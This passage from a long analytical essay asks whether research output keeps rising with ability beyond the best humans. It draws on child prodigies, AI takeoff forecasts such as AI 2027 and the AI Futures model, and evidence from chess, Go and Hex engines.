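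Terence Tao, born in 1975, had better circumstances. He won an Olympiad gold medal at 13, became a full professor at 24 and has written several hundred papers across many areas of mathematics. In 2006 he and Grigori Perelman were two of the four winners of the Fields Medal. Agarwal and Gaule's column, also titled *Invisible geniuses*, mentions that Perelman had achieved a perfect Olympiad score in 1982. Perelman published far fewer papers than Tao, but they included a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces that had been open for about a century. Tao is many times more productive by number of papers, but the prize committee gave them the same award. Tao has also not fully solved every problem he has worked on. His 2019 theorem on the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, covers almost all starting numbers in a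 technical sense, but not all.

William James Sidis (1898–1944) entered Harvard at 11 and lectured to its mathematics club on four-dimensional geometry. As an adult he avoided publicity, took clerical jobs and wrote books, including one on streetcar transfer tickets. He left no important mathematics. Claims that his IQ was above 250 have no sound basis, so he may have been less exceptional than his legend suggests. But his early promise was real, and he largely abandoned academic work.

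Four cases are too few to show how output changes with ability, and we know about these four because they became famous. If ability follows a bell curve, about 2,300 living people are more than 5 SD above the average. Nobody has a list of them, and most have probably never done research. We also can't calculate a ratio of outputs from the four cases, because no common unit covers game theory, Ramanujan's identities and the Poincaré conjecture. The cases do show that extremely able people can still lack the decisive idea, the right education, the time or the wish to do research. An AI company could supply education and time more easily than the idea.

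### A rising curve and a proportional one

The SMPY and Olympiad studies are good evidence against a threshold at any ordinary level of scientific talent. They do not show that output is proportional to ability. That is a much stronger claim, and testing it would require an ability scale with a true zero, which neither SAT nor Olympiad scores have.

These studies could in principle test whether returns are log-linear, but plausible curves differ little within the human range. Suppose researchers 2 SD above the mean in ability typically produce 10 units of output and those at 3 SD produce 13. If each SD multiplies output by the same factor, researchers at 4 SD produce 16.9. If the gains are shrinking, so that the next SD adds only 2 units, they produce 15. Output keeps rising in both cases, and the predictions differ by only about 13%.

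Researchers of equal ability differ in output by far more than that. If one SD of output is a factor of 3, distinguishing 16.9 from 15 would require at least 500 researchers at 4 SD, even with perfect measurements of ability and output. Kell and colleagues studied 320 people near that level, and only about a quarter of them had published anything.

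## What follows if the human curve is extended upward?

Forecasters of AI progress have to assume a shape for the ability–output curve above the human maximum, where there are no researchers to measure. Most start from the gap in ability between an ordinary researcher and an excellent one, and assume that returns stay log-linear above the best human, so another gap of the same size multiplies output by the same factor.

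### Doubling the gap between the median and the best

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *Takeoff Forecast* to support *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that they and their colleagues published in April 2025. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how quickly an AI company could go from automating its programming to building a superintelligence, without buying more computers. For each level of AI along the way, they guessed a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves with that AI's help than with human researchers alone.

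| Level | Ability | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Equals the best human coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Equals the best human AI researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead in every cognitive task | 2,000 |

At each of the first three levels, the company can run 30 AI agents for every human researcher it employs, and each agent finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. The step from 25 to 250 therefore raises only researcher quality.

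Little of the 25 comes from researcher quality. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that speeding up the human staff 30 times, with the same computers, would make progress 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers would multiply that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by another 2.5, based on their survey of eight researchers. They cut the result by roughly half, because copies of one AI system share blind spots, and arrive at about 26. An adjusted version of another small survey gave 24. When they instead estimated each source of speed-up separately and multiplied the estimates, they got 417, which they rejected as too high.

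To get from 25 to 250, they use the survey's figure for research taste alone, a factor of 3.25 between the median researcher and the best, because they reason that engineering will no longer hold research back by this stage. They double this gap on a logarithmic scale, which means squaring 3.25 to get about 10.6, and round the result to 10. For artificial superintelligence, they add another 1.25 of these tenfold steps. That would multiply progress by about 18, but they reduce the factor to 8 because they expect returns on research effort to have fallen by then.

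Squaring a survey answer also magnifies any error in it. If the best researchers' taste were only twice as good as the median researcher's, the step would be a factor of 4 and the multiplier 100. If it were five times as good, the multiplier would be 625. The survey had eight respondents, so either figure is possible.

The tenfold step is also partly a matter of definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the gap by the value of a researcher's work, and they define a superintelligent AI researcher as roughly ten times as valuable as the best human. If extra ability turned out to add little to output, a system would need to be much more able to meet the definition. Their one substantive assumption here is that a researcher ten times as valuable makes the whole company progress ten times as fast on the same computers. This is plausible if the value lies in choosing experiments, since a better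 experiment need not use more computing.

Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how hard such a system would be to build. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that humans need 10 years of research to automate the median researcher and 5 more to match the best, which multiplies the total effort by 1.5. Exceeding the best researcher by twice the gap between median and best then multiplies the total by 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. They expect AI researchers to complete those 19 extra years of human work in about four months. Their 80% intervals for the human work required are 2.3 to 380 years for this step and 2.4 to a million years for going from there to artificial superintelligence.

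### The AI Futures taste scale

The forecasters replaced this method in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) keeps the superintelligent AI researcher as a milestone, defined as surpassing the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. The forecasters now calculate the pace of progress from equations that treat coding and research taste separately, instead of assigning a multiplier to each level by hand. They expect improvements in taste to drive any very rapid takeoff, because faster coding has diminishing returns when the company's computers can run only so many experiments.

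In the new model, taste multiplies the value of experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is the number of useful experiments the company completes in a given time. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 interview on an AI safety research podcast, that a company whose taste is 5 times better gets 5 times as much value from the same experiment computing. By contrast, he recalls that unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster in the model, with taste held fixed.

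The forecasters set the median researcher's taste at 1 and the taste of the top researcher in a thousand, who is about 3.1 SD above the median, at 3.7. They assume that taste is lognormal, so a researcher s standard deviations above the median has a taste of

T(s) = 3.7^(s/3.1)

Each additional SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. An AI system gains a fixed number of SDs each time its effective compute grows by a given factor. Effective compute is the amount of training compute that would give the same capability with older algorithms. The forecasters then convert SDs into taste with the same formula they use for humans, although an upper limit on taste slows its growth far above the human range.

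If a company's best researcher is at 3.1 SD, a system that exceeds this researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best is at 9.3 SD. Without the upper limit, its taste would be 3.7³, or about 51, 14 times the best human's. The corresponding step in *AI 2027* was a factor of 10. The replacement therefore did not make the forecasters more cautious about returns above the human maximum.

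To check the log-linear assumption, the forecasters used the answers of 12 survey respondents. They compared the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. The ratio of the first to the second is 1 if returns are log-linear and below 1 if returns weaken near the top. The result depends on how far above the median the top researcher is assumed to be. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000 (about 3.1 SD above the median), and 0.95 if the best of 100 (about 2.3 SD above).

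The forecasters advise great caution about this result. Twelve people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence even about the human range, and no evidence about anyone above it. One critic of the model said he had no idea whether a researcher 9 SD above the median would find ideas 50 times better.

Another weakness is that the model averages taste over all of a company's researchers, once AI systems have replaced the weaker ones. The best few probably matter more than an average implies, because they choose directions for everyone else. A company that put one far better researcher in charge might gain more than the model predicts, if its staff followed that researcher's advice.

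In the 2026 interview, Lifland described the same way of extending taste upward and gave no new value for the best human. He and his colleagues estimate the human range mainly from surveys, and they estimate how fast AI will move through it from how fast AI did so in other fields. He called the rate at which taste improves with general capability the most important number for predicting a fast takeoff, and said that essentially no one had studied it publicly. Researchers have since begun to test how well AI models judge research proposals, which is one part of taste.

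### Rank, standard deviations and many Earths

How much an AI system improves with each increase in effective compute depends on the scale used to measure it. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed and improve the quality of each copy. He expresses the gain in quality either as a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession or as about 1.2 standard deviations.

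A software engineer who moves from 1,000th best in the world to 50th has improved 20-fold in rank. To extend this scale to a system that is already the best, Greenblatt imagines many Earths, each with its own population. Moving from 10th best to best is a tenfold improvement, and another tenfold improvement means being the best across ten Earths. On this scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the number of Earths by 20.

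On the SD scale, the number of Earths needed to find one person at a given level grows faster and faster as the level rises. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is just under 5 SD above the median. Someone at 6 SD would be the best in about 500 Earths, and someone at 7 SD the best in about 400,000. The SD and rank scales disagree most far above the human maximum, because a bell curve thins out ever more steeply while the rank scale is based on a steady rate of thinning.

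Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. He starts with a system that is about the tenth-best human AI researcher, or roughly 4.4 SD above the median in a profession of 2 million. Six 20-fold improvements in rank would make it the best researcher among about 6 million Earths, or 7.4 SD above the median. Six gains of 1.2 SD would instead put it at roughly 11 SD, making it the best among about 3 × 10²¹ Earths.

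Applying the AI Futures factor of 1.53 per SD gives a rough idea of what this disagreement means for research. For the same increase in effective compute, the system gains 3 SD on the rank scale, which improves its taste by a factor of 3.5, or 7.2 SD on the SD scale, which improves it by a factor of 21. These figures are approximate because the AI Futures figure describes researchers at an AI company and Greenblatt's describes a whole profession, but the results still differ greatly depending on the choice of scale, which human data cannot settle.

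In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt prefers SD overall but thinks rank may be more accurate close to the best humans. His figure of 1.2 comes mainly from tests that both people and AI models have taken. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and its scores were higher by between 0.5 SD (on the SAT) and 1.9 SD (on an advanced calculus exam). Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved by about 1 SD on programming and mathematics contests, and he thinks each step took roughly ten times the effective compute.

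These tests measure how far AI systems move relative to human test-takers, not how much research they produce. Their problems also have known answers, so it is easier to train an AI system on them than on research taste. Greenblatt gets a much steeper rate, up to 6 SD per tenfold increase, by extrapolating the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans. He gives this estimate little weight and calls his own margin of error huge.

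He rejects the rank scale far above human level because he thinks it underrates programs that play the board game Go. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could now build with a large training budget would have 3 to 8 tenfold increases in effective compute over the first program that beat the best human. On the rank scale, five such increases would make a program equal to the best player from about 3 million Earths, but he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

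Greenblatt treats the many Earths only as a way of picturing how far the underlying ability has risen. He expects human variation to stop at around 7 to 9 SD, because brains are limited in size and energy use, so an AI system at 11 SD would exceed any possible human.

A separate estimate in the post doesn't use effective compute. If AI systems take two years to cross the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers, and automation then compresses five years of ordinary progress into one, the systems would rise by another 2.5 gaps of that size. Greenblatt puts each gap at about 3 SD, so the rise would be about 7.5 SD, close to his other result of 7.2. The agreement is some reassurance about how far ability would rise, but neither method measures what the extra ability would produce.

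The best researchers at AI companies seem much better than the median at getting results from a fixed amount of computing, so he doesn't expect returns to collapse as soon as an AI system passes them. But 6 SD above the best human is a larger gap than the one between the median and the best. He thinks returns could plausibly diminish sharply a little beyond the human range, even though nothing within that range suggests it.

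### Would a thousand Earths contain a researcher ten times better?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine extra Earths, but use them to argue about output directly. They start from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. By analogy, they suggest that the best possible human researcher may be about as far above today's best as today's best are above their more ordinary colleagues. A thousand Earths, or perhaps a million, would contain someone with about ten times the taste of the best living researcher. They describe the argument as highly speculative.

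Their later taste scale does not support a figure that high. The best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 SD above the mean. With a thousand times as many researchers, the best would be at about 4.8 SD, and with a million times as many, at about 6.0 SD. Taste increases by a factor of 1.53 per SD on this scale, so the best researcher's taste would be 2.0 times the present best in the first case and 3.4 times in the second.

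A tenfold improvement from a thousand Earths requires a heavier tail than a lognormal has. A power law would produce it if researchers with ten times the taste were a thousand times rarer. Publication data show that the two distributions are hard to tell apart in ordinary samples, so the tenfold figure is possible. But it requires an assumption about the most extreme researchers that the forecasters' later model does not make.

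Kokotajlo and Lifland add that human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds. An AI system could have a larger network than a brain or a better way of learning, so the best possible human need not be the limit. They estimate that choosing better experiments alone could yield at least a 1,000-fold improvement over top humans. This is a judgement about what is possible in principle, not about how much ability a system would need to get there.

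### Chaining a constant speed-up

Tom Davidson, who builds mathematical models of how AI might speed up its own development, instead converts gains in researcher quality into an equivalent number of extra researchers. He does this because economists have data on how progress changes with the number of researchers, but none on researchers better than any human.

Davidson illustrates the method by supposing that a 1 SD increase in researchers' productivity is worth as much as tripling their number, and that tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further SD also speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5. A genius who made progress ten times as fast would be 5.7 SDs above an ordinary researcher and would count as about 500 ordinary researchers.

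Davidson accepts that 500 ordinary researchers could not replace such a genius, and that real copies would stop helping long before their number became enormous. He argues that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The model counts better researchers as extra copies, but it lets the copies keep helping without limit, as he expects better researchers to do. The result is right if the first step speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 and every later step does the same.

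The factor of 1.5 is close to the 1.53 per SD in the AI Futures taste scale, but Davidson chose it as an example, so the match is not independent confirmation. In his actual model, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes progress about 4 times as fast. When he recalculated this from the *AI 2027* survey and Greenblatt's scale, he got 2.2 times, and concluded that he might have given quality too much weight. The difference narrows after accounting for the compute that Greenblatt devotes to speed and extra copies, but it still matters because it compounds. Over a millionfold increase in effective compute, a factor of 4 gives a speed-up of about 4,000, while a factor of 2.2 gives about 110.

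One reader of Davidson's model objected that, a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances each month that no number of humans working in parallel could make in a month. Someone who could read and understand the entire internet would approach every problem from an unusual direction, and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. Each new system that became the world's most intelligent could do the same. Returns to ability would then be higher above the human maximum than below it.

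Davidson found this plausible and suggested looking for the effect among humans by comparing the best researcher in a field with both the tenth best and the median. If being first brings a special advantage, the factor per SD should rise towards the top. But reading everything gives a system a one-time gain in breadth, which further ability doesn't repeat. A system that makes all the discoveries it finds easy also leaves harder ones for its successor. Still, the objection shows that the constant factor is a choice, because human data don't rule out a rising factor any more than a falling one.

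### Two curves that agree about humans

A worked example shows how little the human range constrains the rest of the curve. The first of the two curves below is the AI Futures exponential without its upper limit, 3.7^(x/3.1), where x is the number of SD above the median. The second is invented here for comparison, and no forecaster proposes it:

10 / (1 + 9e^(−0.537x))

It also gives 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for one at 3.1 SD, but levels off towards 10.

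| SD above the median | Exponential | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.55 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 45 | 9.3 |

Between the median and 3.1 SD, the two curves differ by at most about 6%. If one SD of output is a factor of 3, as in the earlier invented example, telling them apart at the midpoint would take a sample of about 3,000 researchers at exactly that level of ability.

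The survey of 12 people cannot distinguish the exponential from the levelling curve either. For a group of 1,000, the exponential predicts a ratio of 1 between the gain per SD near the top and the gain per SD over the whole upper half. The levelling curve predicts 0.93, or 0.97 if one compares the factors instead of their logarithms. The survey gave 1.01 for a group of 1,000 and 0.95 for a group of 100, but if a few respondents had answered differently, either figure could have changed by more than the gap between the curves.

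At 9 SD, however, the exponential gives research taste about 12 times as good as that of the researcher at 3.1 SD, while the levelling curve gives only 2.5 times. Replacing the factor of 10 in *AI 2027* with 2.5 would lower the multiplier for a superintelligent AI researcher from 250 to about 60.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that it would be a strange coincidence if the limit on research ability lay exactly at the best human yet measured. This is a good argument against a curve that stops at 3.7, but a much weaker one against a curve that levels off at 10, which would let a system far above the human maximum be almost three times as good as the best researcher. The value of 10 is arbitrary. A similar curve that levels off at 100 gives 33 at 9 SD and matches the exponential even more closely across the range of human researchers.

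### From apes to humans

Comparisons between species cover a much wider range of ability than comparisons between people. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses human evolution from ape-like ancestors to argue that returns on intelligence do not fall off steeply. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon.

Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder for evolution to achieve than the last, the later stages should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution also works by random mutation and selection, without foresight, so he expects researchers who deliberately improve an AI system to do better.

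He then considers how much energy a brain uses. A mutation that makes the brain more efficient lets an animal think as well as before with a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in its immune system. If extra thinking were of little use, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead they grew, and the human brain now uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky infers that, over most of this period, the benefit of more thinking outweighed the energy it required.

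He concedes that the pressure towards larger brains seems to have weakened recently. Neanderthals, for example, may have had larger brains than modern humans. Also, the benefit he infers is reproductive success, which can differ greatly from success in research, as he notes of John von Neumann, who had only one child.

Both arguments are mainly about how hard it is to produce intelligence and whether it helps an animal survive. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is more relevant to the ability–output curve, because it concerns what more intelligent creatures achieve, but it does not isolate the effect of a better brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who opposed Yudkowsky in a long public debate about intelligence explosions, attributes much of the human advantage to culture. No individual could have worked out how to reach the Moon alone, but humans learn from one another, so each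 generation starts with the discoveries of the last.

If culture explains most of the difference, the large gain came from crossing a threshold once, when discoveries began to accumulate instead of mostly dying with the animal that made them. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously, and gives an example in which going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of knowledge multiplies a society's output far more than going from 1% to 99%. An AI researcher would start with most of humanity's written knowledge, so it could not gain by crossing the same threshold.

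He replies that culture depends on intelligence too. Chimpanzees with a perfect way of sharing knowledge would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years. He adds that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be surprising if the benefits of sharing had come all at once. Humans may have used only a small part of those benefits, since they cannot copy a skill directly from one mind to another as AI systems might. The advantage of copying skills, however, would come from having many AI researchers who share what they learn, not from the quality of each one.

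The linear algebra example is the better support for high returns to quality, because it describes work that a less able mind cannot do at all, however many colleagues or years it has. But no one can convert it into a factor per SD. Chimpanzees produce no research, so the ratio of human output to theirs is infinite, and the scale that puts the best AI researcher at 3.1 SD doesn't cover chimpanzees. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the same problem at the upper end. If an AI system makes discoveries that humans would never have made, its progress multiplier for those discoveries is infinite, and they say they are unsure how to handle this.

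## What do game-playing programs show about returns beyond human skill?

Board games offer the best evidence on whether returns to skill change above the human maximum. Programs far stronger than any human play by the same rules as people, and win rates measure a stronger player's advantage in a way that isn't possible in research.

### Ratings and odds

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating scale that most chess players use. If player A has a rating of R_A and player B has a rating of R_B, A's expected score per game is

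E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 200 points raises it to 0.76. The odds, E / (1 − E), follow a simpler rule, because they equal 10 raised to the power of the lead divided by 400. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1.

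Elo predicts results only from differences in rating, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Like the SD scale, it has no true zero. Ratings from separate groups of players are also hard to compare. The public training project for KataGo, a leading Go program, rates its best networks at about 14,000, but only because its scale puts random play near zero.

### One move deeper in chess

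A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves, measured in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. If each player had 10 possible moves each turn, looking four plies ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and six plies would mean a million. Each extra ply multiplies the computation by a roughly constant factor.

Ken Thompson was the first to measure how much an extra ply of search improves a chess program. He made versions of Belle, a machine he had helped build at Bell Labs, play each other at different depths. Belle was searching eight plies ahead when it won its first computer championship in 1978, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points in Thompson's first experiment and 217 in a second, with his colleague Joe Condon. If a ply multiplies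 the number of positions by about 5.5, then 246 points per ply is about 100 points per doubling of computation.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) found that these experiments were too small to show whether the gains were shrinking. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and a program that scores 15 out of 20 could have a true advantage of anywhere from about 40 to 480 rating points. Heinz therefore had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself, with at least 1,050 in each match.

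| Plies searched | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

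The gain from one more ply fell by half, from 169 points to 84. Draws account for part of the fall. Excluding draws, the deeper version won 85% of games at 7 plies against 6, and 75% at 12 against 11. Those results correspond to leads of about 300 and 190 points, a drop of a little over a third. The extra ply still helped the program win, but a growing share of games were drawn because the shallower version made no mistake serious enough to lose.

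Heinz's experiment shows diminishing returns from each additional ply with 95% confidence. It is better evidence than the earlier experiments, although he tested only one program, playing against a copy of itself.

### Training, hardware and software

A program can also use computation before the game, to train a neural network. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used DeepMind's AlphaZero method, in which a program learns entirely by playing itself. His boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, so he could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

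Networks with very little training played no better than chance. Beyond a certain amount, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points to a network's rating, until the rating levelled off at perfect play. A network with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that the result would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. Playing Hex well might then amount to having a larger pool of strategies to choose from, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

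He also found that training could replace search. A network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to reach the same strength, much as a researcher with better judgement might need less time to think through a problem.

Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked at the history of real programs instead. A tenfold increase in computation went with a gain of 242 rating points in chess from 1957 to 2019, and 246 in Go. One straight line fits the chess programs fairly well, from novices to programs far above the human maximum, so a tenfold increase went with about the same gain after programs passed the best human as before. The fit is less reliable past that point because the ratings after 2006 come from machines playing machines.

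Neil Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computation. That probably overstates the role of hardware, because programmers were improving the software over the same decades, and a correlation cannot separate the effects of two things that rise together. The researchers also cite a finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat him in the 1990s.

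### How far past the best humans?

In July 2021 the best chess program, Stockfish 13, had a rating of 3,547. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The 665-point difference implies an expected score for Carlsen of about 2%. By 2025 the leading programs were rated roughly 3,650. These comparisons are approximate, because top programs now play almost entirely against one another.

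Handicap games allow a more direct comparison. By 2025, a version of the program Leela was beating many grandmasters in fast games that it started without one of its knights.

In Go, Neil Thompson and colleagues give a rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, and 3,800 for the top human, Shin Jinseo. DeepMind rated the program at 5,185. Either rating implies odds of more than 2,000 to 1 that AlphaGo Zero would beat Shin in a game. But AlphaGo Zero never played a public match against a professional, so its rating depends on games against other programs. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had won 60 online games against professionals and lost none.

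Go also has a traditional handicap, in which the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game. In January 2018 the program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, played two games against the program HanDol with a two-stone handicap and won one. Players commonly estimate that the best programs are two or three stones stronger than the best professionals.

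The size of machines' lead over the best humans in Go depends on the scale, as it does with researchers. The lead is two or three stones. Each amateur rank is worth about one stone, and nearly forty ranks separate a beginner from a top professional, so on this scale machines have added less than a tenth to the range of human skill. In Elo, they have added more than 1,300 points, which corresponds to odds of 2,000 to 1 and is about twice the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish 13.

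A high rating also doesn't guarantee superiority over every opponent. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to exploit KataGo. Ordinary amateurs could beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. A researcher far above the human maximum on average could likewise have weaknesses that a good human would notice.

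### A square-root law

A worked example shows how the same gain can look large or small. Suppose that each doubling of computation adds 60 points. This is a realistic figure for chess, since Deep Blue's designers assumed 200 points per tenfold increase, which is 60 per doubling. If a program gets C times as much computation as its opponent, then

rating gain = 60 × log₂ C

odds = 10^(60 × log₂ C / 400) = C^0.498, or roughly √C

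| Computation | Rating gain | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 1.4 to 1 | 58.5% |
| 32 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 84.9% |
| 1,024 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 96.9% |
| 1,048,576 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A 1,024-fold increase is ten doublings, so it adds 600 points and gives odds of about 32 to 1. All three columns describe the same program, but its rating grows with the logarithm of computation, its odds grow with the square root of computation, and its expected score flattens out as it approaches 100%. Doubling the odds therefore takes four times the computation.

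Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that any steady gain in Elo per doubling implies a power law of this kind, and they found such gains in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent, which is the Elo gain per tenfold increase divided by 400, is about 0.6 for the chess and Go programs in the historical study and 1.25 for Jones's Hex networks. A tenfold increase in training therefore gives a Hex network odds of about 18 to 1. Returns to computation in Hex diminished when measured in rating points but increased when measured in odds.

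Better software can raise a program's rating as much as a large increase in hardware would. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 on 2.4 billion. At 60 points per doubling of computation, Rybka's slower computer should have lowered its rating by about 140 points, but it was rated 500 points higher. Its better software therefore added about 640 points, as much as a 1,600-fold increase in computation would. Deep Blue's rating is uncertain because it played so few games, but the comparison also leaves out its special-purpose chess chips, so the gain from software could be larger.

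### Computation to skill, and skill to results

People who argue from games to research often confuse two curves. One relates computation to skill, such as a gain of 60 Elo points per doubling of computation. The other relates skill to results, and corresponds to the ability–output curve for researchers. Yudkowsky sketches a pessimistic case in which exponentially more computation yields only linear gains in performance, so an AI system's attempts to improve itself soon stall. Chess fits the premise if performance means Elo. But this shows only that greater skill takes much more computation, not how much a better researcher would achieve, which is what a company that already has one wants to know.

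The same logarithmic relation between skill and computation can produce quite different growth in output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in computation makes an AI researcher 1 SD better. If each SD doubles the researcher's output, a thousandfold increase in computation adds 3 SD and multiplies output by 8. If each SD instead multiplies output by 10, output rises a thousandfold, in proportion to computation.

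Games measure the first curve well but provide much less evidence about the second, because Elo defines skill by results. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 by definition, just as output rises in a straight line with ability if we measure ability by output. The exponential relation between rating and odds is therefore not evidence that returns to research ability are log-linear. Converting ratings into standard deviations, as Greenblatt does for AlphaGo Zero in his Redwood Research post, only changes the measure of skill.

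The value of extra skill also depends on the task. Against a club player rated 2,000, the expected score is 99.4% for Carlsen at his peak and 99.99% for Stockfish 13, so the program's extra 665 points add about half a percentage point. Against Carlsen, the same 665 points raise the expected score from 50% to 98%. A superhuman researcher might similarly add little on problems that good humans solve reliably, but a lot on problems at the limit of what the best humans can do.

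A highly skilled player can also beat a large number of less skilled ones working together. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team", whose members chose each move by vote. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves, though he said that he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky judges that the team played far better than its best member could have alone, so its size helped a great deal but did not quite make up for Kasparov's skill. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the game is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kasparov could read the team's discussions.

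### Perfect play

More skill stops helping once a player reaches the ceiling, which in a game is perfect play. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the simplest case, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A child can learn to play this well, and no opponent, however intelligent, could do better than draw against that child.

Checkers is far more complex, with about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that it too is a draw with perfect play, after a computation that had begun in 1989. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, was already so close to perfect that even a perfect player would have gained little against him. He lost only a handful of serious games in some forty years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

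In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues came close to solving two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Against their program's strategy, even the best possible opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand on average. But even at the limit of skill, the result depends on the opponent. A strategy that can't lose in the long run does not necessarily win the most from a weak opponent, because a less cautious player who spotted that opponent's habits could win more.

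Nobody has solved chess, but the growing share of draws suggests that the best programs are approaching a ceiling. Nearly every game between top programs from the normal starting position ends in a draw, so organisers use unbalanced starting positions instead. If one program wins 2% of its games against another and draws the rest, it scores 51%, which is a lead of only about 7 Elo points. It might be much more skilled than its opponent but have few chances to turn that skill into wins. Both programs would still win almost every game against humans.

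The gap between the human maximum and the ceiling of perfect play therefore varies greatly. It is zero in noughts and crosses, small in checkers, and at least several hundred Elo points in chess. Larger and harder games leave more room for skill but take more computation to play perfectly. In Jones's experiments, each row and column added to the board widened the gap between random and perfect play by about 500 Elo points and multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Centuries of study by very able people did not bring humans close to the ceiling in chess, so long experience in a field is weak evidence that its best people are near the limit. Whether research problems have ceilings is a separate question.

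### Fixed rules, free trials and an opponent

High skill is easier to acquire and easier to see in games than in research. A chess program can compute exactly which position will follow each move, so it can work out the consequences of a plan without carrying it out. A researcher usually can't, because whether a plan works depends on facts the research is meant to discover.

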